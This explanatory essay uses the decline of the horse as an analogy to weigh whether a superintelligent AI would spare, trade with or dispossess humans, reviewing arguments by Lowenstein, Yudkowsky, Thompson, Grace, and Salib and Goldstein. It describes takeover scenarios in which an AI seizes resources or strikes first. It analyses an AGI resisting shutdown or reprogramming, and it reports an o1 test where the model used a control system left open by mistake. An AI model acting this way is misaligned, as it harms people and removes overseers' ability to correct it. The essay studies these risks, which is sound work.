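A tractor is property, so its owner decides what to do with it, and other people can tax the owner, outvote him or sell him things. A capable enough AI system could instead have its own goals, control resources and choose whom to deal with. People would then have roughly the relationship to it that horses had to farmers. Shares and votes would protect people only if the AI had some reason to respect property and elections.

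Most writers on this possibility are thinking of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They disagree about whether an ASI would need anything from people and what it would do if it didn't.

### Lowenstein's argument from the horse

Matthew Lowenstein, a historian of modern China at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes the comparison at length in a working paper, *The Obsolescence of the Horse*. He said in an interview that he took up the subject because he was afraid of what AI might do, and found that people close to the technology were afraid too.

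Lowenstein's history covers nearly 6,000 years, and for almost all of that time, better technology made people want more horses. They used them mainly for war at first, then for farming from the Middle Ages, and later for industry. For generations, people wrongly predicted that canals, railways or even bicycles would end the demand for horses. By about 1920, Lowenstein says, machines could do almost everything better than a horse, and economic growth stopped helping horses. His outline is right, though 1920 is a little early for farms, where tractors could not yet weed maize.

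He draws a warning about AI from this. His first premise is that keeping a being has a high opportunity cost once it is no longer useful and nobody values it enough for its own sake. An AI that was not trying to promote human welfare would have strong reasons to use the resources people live on, even if it bore them no ill will. Horses also declined without ill will, because breeders simply stopped breeding them. But competition for land did not drive them out, since hay was getting cheaper as their numbers fell.

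Another difference, which Lowenstein does not discuss in the interview, is that farmers fed their horses, while people grow their own food and run their own power stations. A farmer who no longer needed a horse only had to stop paying for it. An AI that had no use for people would save nothing by ignoring them, and would have to buy or seize what they have if it wanted it. Bison and wolves are a better comparison, because they also fed themselves until farmers and ranchers took over their land. They show that a stronger species may take what a weaker one lives on, but whether an AI would do so depends on its goals.

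The second premise is that affection is not enough. People were fond of horses, Lowenstein says, but not fond enough to set aside huge areas of land forever to grow their feed. The history supports this, although affection also explains why millions of horses remain.

Lowenstein also argues that neither trade nor competition among ASIs would protect people. Horses support the point about trade, since they kept a comparative advantage in some jobs and were replaced anyway. The evidence on competition is mixed. Southern farmers bought horses cheaply when northern farmers no longer wanted them, so having several potential employers helped for a while. Once every farmer could get a suitable tractor, competition hurt horses, because a farmer who kept a team out of affection had higher costs than the neighbours. Rival ASIs would therefore protect people only while at least one of them still had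 a use for people or cared about them.

Lowenstein concludes that people should consider dramatically slowing or stopping the development of advanced AI. The history of horses makes it plausible that beings do badly when they are useless and little valued, as he claims, but he needs other evidence to show that AI systems will value people so little.

### Would an ASI spare a little sunlight?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, disagrees with optimists who think people would be safe because the solar system is so big that an ASI would not need Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines an ASI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the ASI would lose almost no light by leaving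 a gap for it, but he argues that it still would not leave one.

The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. He could afford to give any particular stranger $77, but he doesn't, because being able to afford the gift doesn't give him a reason to make it.

Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could trade with an ASI for Earth's sunlight. They would have to use the light to make something the ASI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light itself. He compares this to selling Arnault a single Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the Oreo, he could buy one for less elsewhere.

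He adds that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory or protect Native Americans. Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with them, but often gained more by taking their land. The second example fits his argument better because Native Americans, unlike horses, held the land and could bargain over it. The United States ratified more than 300 treaties with Native nations and broke many of them.

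The argument so far assumes that some ASI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting this is that companies want AI that solves hard problems, and they train it to keep trying when it fails. If a company built an ASI that was content with one solar panel in the woods, he argues, the company would consider that ASI a failure and build another one.

His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The server failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server that returned the text. This is good evidence that training can make a model persist in finishing a task. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would seek ever more energy, because o1's task ended when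 it found the text. Yudkowsky also argues that one ASI without such a limit would be enough to use up the light, but that depends on whether other ASIs or people could stop it.

### Why a ruler might leave people something

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) is more hopeful, even about an ASI that doesn't care about people and is too strong for any government to punish. He imagines one that wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips.

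If there are several ASIs and people can move between them, an ASI that takes everything its zinc producers make will drive them to a rival, so it does better by taking only part. If there is only one ASI, people can't leave, but it still has a reason to take less than everything, because people who lose everything will produce less next year. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators, who may tax their subjects moderately to keep them productive.

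Let $S$ be what the ASI gets this year by taking everything, $s$ what it gets in each later year if it does so, and $T$ what it gets every year by taxing. If it values next year's income at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, it will tax if

$$\delta\,(S - s) \geq S - T$$

If $S$ is 100, $T$ is 60 and $s$ is 20, the ASI will tax as long as $\delta$ is at least one half. An ASI that expects to last for centuries should easily be that patient. Thompson therefore warns that training AI to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have proposed, could backfire.

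A horse's owner in 1900 was in much the same position as this ASI. The owner took nearly everything the horse produced, but fed it well because a starved horse pulls badly. This restraint lasted only as long as the horse was the best way to do the work. Thompson assumes people will stay useful, because an ASI would have more valuable work to do than making zinc.

Patience can hurt people if that assumption fails. Suppose the ASI collects 60 a year in tax from people, but could spend 200 once to clear them off the land and install machines that yield 80 a year. The change would pay for itself in ten years, so a patient ASI would make it, while an impatient one might not. Thompson argues that disaster requires an impatient ASI and people who can neither punish it nor leave. The horse's history suggests that disaster could also happen under a patient ASI, if machines could make better use of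 what people live on.

Thompson's last case is an ASI that has only one chance to take from people. It cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced, so people could make only what they need for themselves until it paid them in advance. Horses could not have organised anything like this. But withholding zinc works only if the ASI needs people to make it and would otherwise leave them alone, because refusing to work would not stop an ASI that wanted the mines for itself.

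### Ants, horses and the ability to make a deal

*We don't trade with ants* (Katja Grace, 2023) responds to the common argument that advanced AI won't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Grace thinks this argument is wrong about why people don't trade with ants. Ants could do a lot of valuable work, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks and chasing other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which might cost $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

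People can't force ants to do this work, and they can't trade for it because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would offer in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a very simple message would help both sides. If people could offer ants honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, they would not have to poison them. AI systems can already talk to people, so the communication obstacle would not apply to them.

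Horses are an intermediate case. They learned spoken commands, responded to reins and could follow a familiar delivery round almost unaided. People could also tell when a horse was frightened or lame. This communication made horses far more useful than ants, but it was limited to instructions and signs of distress. A horse could not agree to work this summer in return for hay next winter, or complain to anyone if the hay didn't come. Its owner could therefore get the benefits of communication without owing the horse anything.

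Being able to communicate also didn't help horses once tractors could do their work. Grace accepts that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, which would make people less useful to AI than ants could be to people. She suggests that people might still have something to sell, since even an unskilled creature can agree to move out of the way. But an AI would pay no more for that than it would cost to remove them by force, so the price would fall if that cost did. Grace's argument therefore answers the comparison with ants but largely fails to answer the one with horses.

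### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

A deal also needs someone to enforce it. At present an AI system, like a horse, cannot legally own anything or make a binding contract, and its owner may replace it with a better one. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that keeping AGI in this legal position would be dangerous. A company would want to shut down or reprogram an AGI whose goals matched its own only 40 per cent of the time if it could have one that matched 80 per cent. The AGI would have a reason to resist, since it could not pursue its goals after being replaced, and each side would have a reason to strike first.

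They illustrate this with invented payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides would be better off with peace than with war. But whatever the other side does, each gets more by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

Giving AI systems a right not to be harmed would not reliably solve the problem. People would give something up to respect that right and get little in return, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient. An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* compares such rights to the protection people give some animals. A treaty not to attack would fail too, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other.

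Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as corporations can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could make the buyer provide it. In their model, each such exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack.

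Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But both sides in each case were people of similar ability, and neither case shows what happens when one side stops needing the other.

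The model's result also depends heavily on how much the AI discounts the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth a fraction $d$ less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only $3/d$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $d$ is below 0.06 per cent. With one exchange a day, the AI could discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year and still do better by trading. With one exchange a year, trade would almost never be worth more than an attack.

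An AI that expected human work to lose its value would also have less reason to stay at peace. If it foresaw only 1,000 more useful exchanges, they would be worth 3,000 to it, less than the 5,000 it would get by attacking. It could even make those exchanges first and attack afterwards, much as farmers worked a horse for fifteen years and then sold it to the butcher. The model rules out this strategy by fixing an attacker's total at 5,000 however much it has already earned, but a real AI would keep its earnings.

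Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal depends on people remaining useful. They rely on Noah Smith's argument that comparative advantage will protect people while AI is short of chips. If AI is short of energy instead, they write, it will do better to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark." They also accept that rights would not restrain an AI powerful enough to win a war with hardly any losses.

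This makes it risky to let an AI grow rich. Salib and Goldstein think the risk is worth taking with moderately powerful AI, because in their model war is practically certain if AIs have no rights. That certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. Suppose instead that the chance of war without AI rights is 20 per cent, and that people would lose half of such wars. If rights cut the chance of war to 10 per cent but made the AI strong enough to win every time, the chance of human defeat would be 10 per cent either way.

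Salib and Goldstein would reduce this danger by attaching duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, and would have to report how they used their computing power. They would also have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. These rules seem sensible, but a government would have to enforce them, and the proposal is meant for AI that people can no longer fully control.

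Giving AI systems rights could leave people poorer even if it kept the peace. While AI is property, its earnings belong to people, and a government can tax or redistribute them. An AI that owned its earnings could spend them on its own goals, and people might lose much of the income they would need once their own work paid little. That loss could be worth accepting if the AI would otherwise fight, but it would be a bad trade if the AI was content to be property.

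### An AI that values people a little

Yudkowsky allows one exception to his argument, which is that an ASI would leave Earth its sunlight if its goals included some fondness for something that lives there. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more, but still only part of that sunlight.

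How much an AI's slight fondness for people would help them depends on how much energy the AI controls. Suppose it devotes a millionth of that energy to people. If it controls all the Sun's output, they get about 2,200 times the light that now falls on Earth. If it controls only the light that falls on Earth, they get about 174 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of the power their bodies use. Lowenstein's view that the AI would give up a lot by keeping people and Yudkowsky's view that it would give up very little can therefore both be right, the first while the AI is confined to Earth and the second once it can use the rest of the solar system. A mildly friendly AI would be most dangerous early on, unless it was willing to wait until it controlled more energy.

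Competition among AI systems would also matter most in that early period. An AI that spent a quarter of its income on people might lose out to one that spent nothing, but spending a billionth would hardly affect its ability to compete. American farmers were closer to the first case, because feeding their working horses took so much cropland that slight affection would not have been enough reason to keep them all.

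What the AI valued about people would matter as much as how strongly it valued them. Riders and racegoers kept horses going as a species, but they wanted Quarter Horses more than Suffolk draft horses, and they decided which animals would breed. An AI that was fond of people in this way might keep only a few thousand of them, or only the kind it found agreeable. If it cared about what people want for themselves, it would have a reason to let them keep their homes and their elections, even when it disliked the results.

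Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could use current methods to give an ASI such goals. Salib and Goldstein raise a more hopeful possibility, which they call speculative, that AI trained on human writing will come to prefer that people do certain tasks. The history of horses cannot settle this disagreement, because horses had no influence over what people came to value, whereas people choose what AI systems learn from, test how they behave and decide which ones to release.
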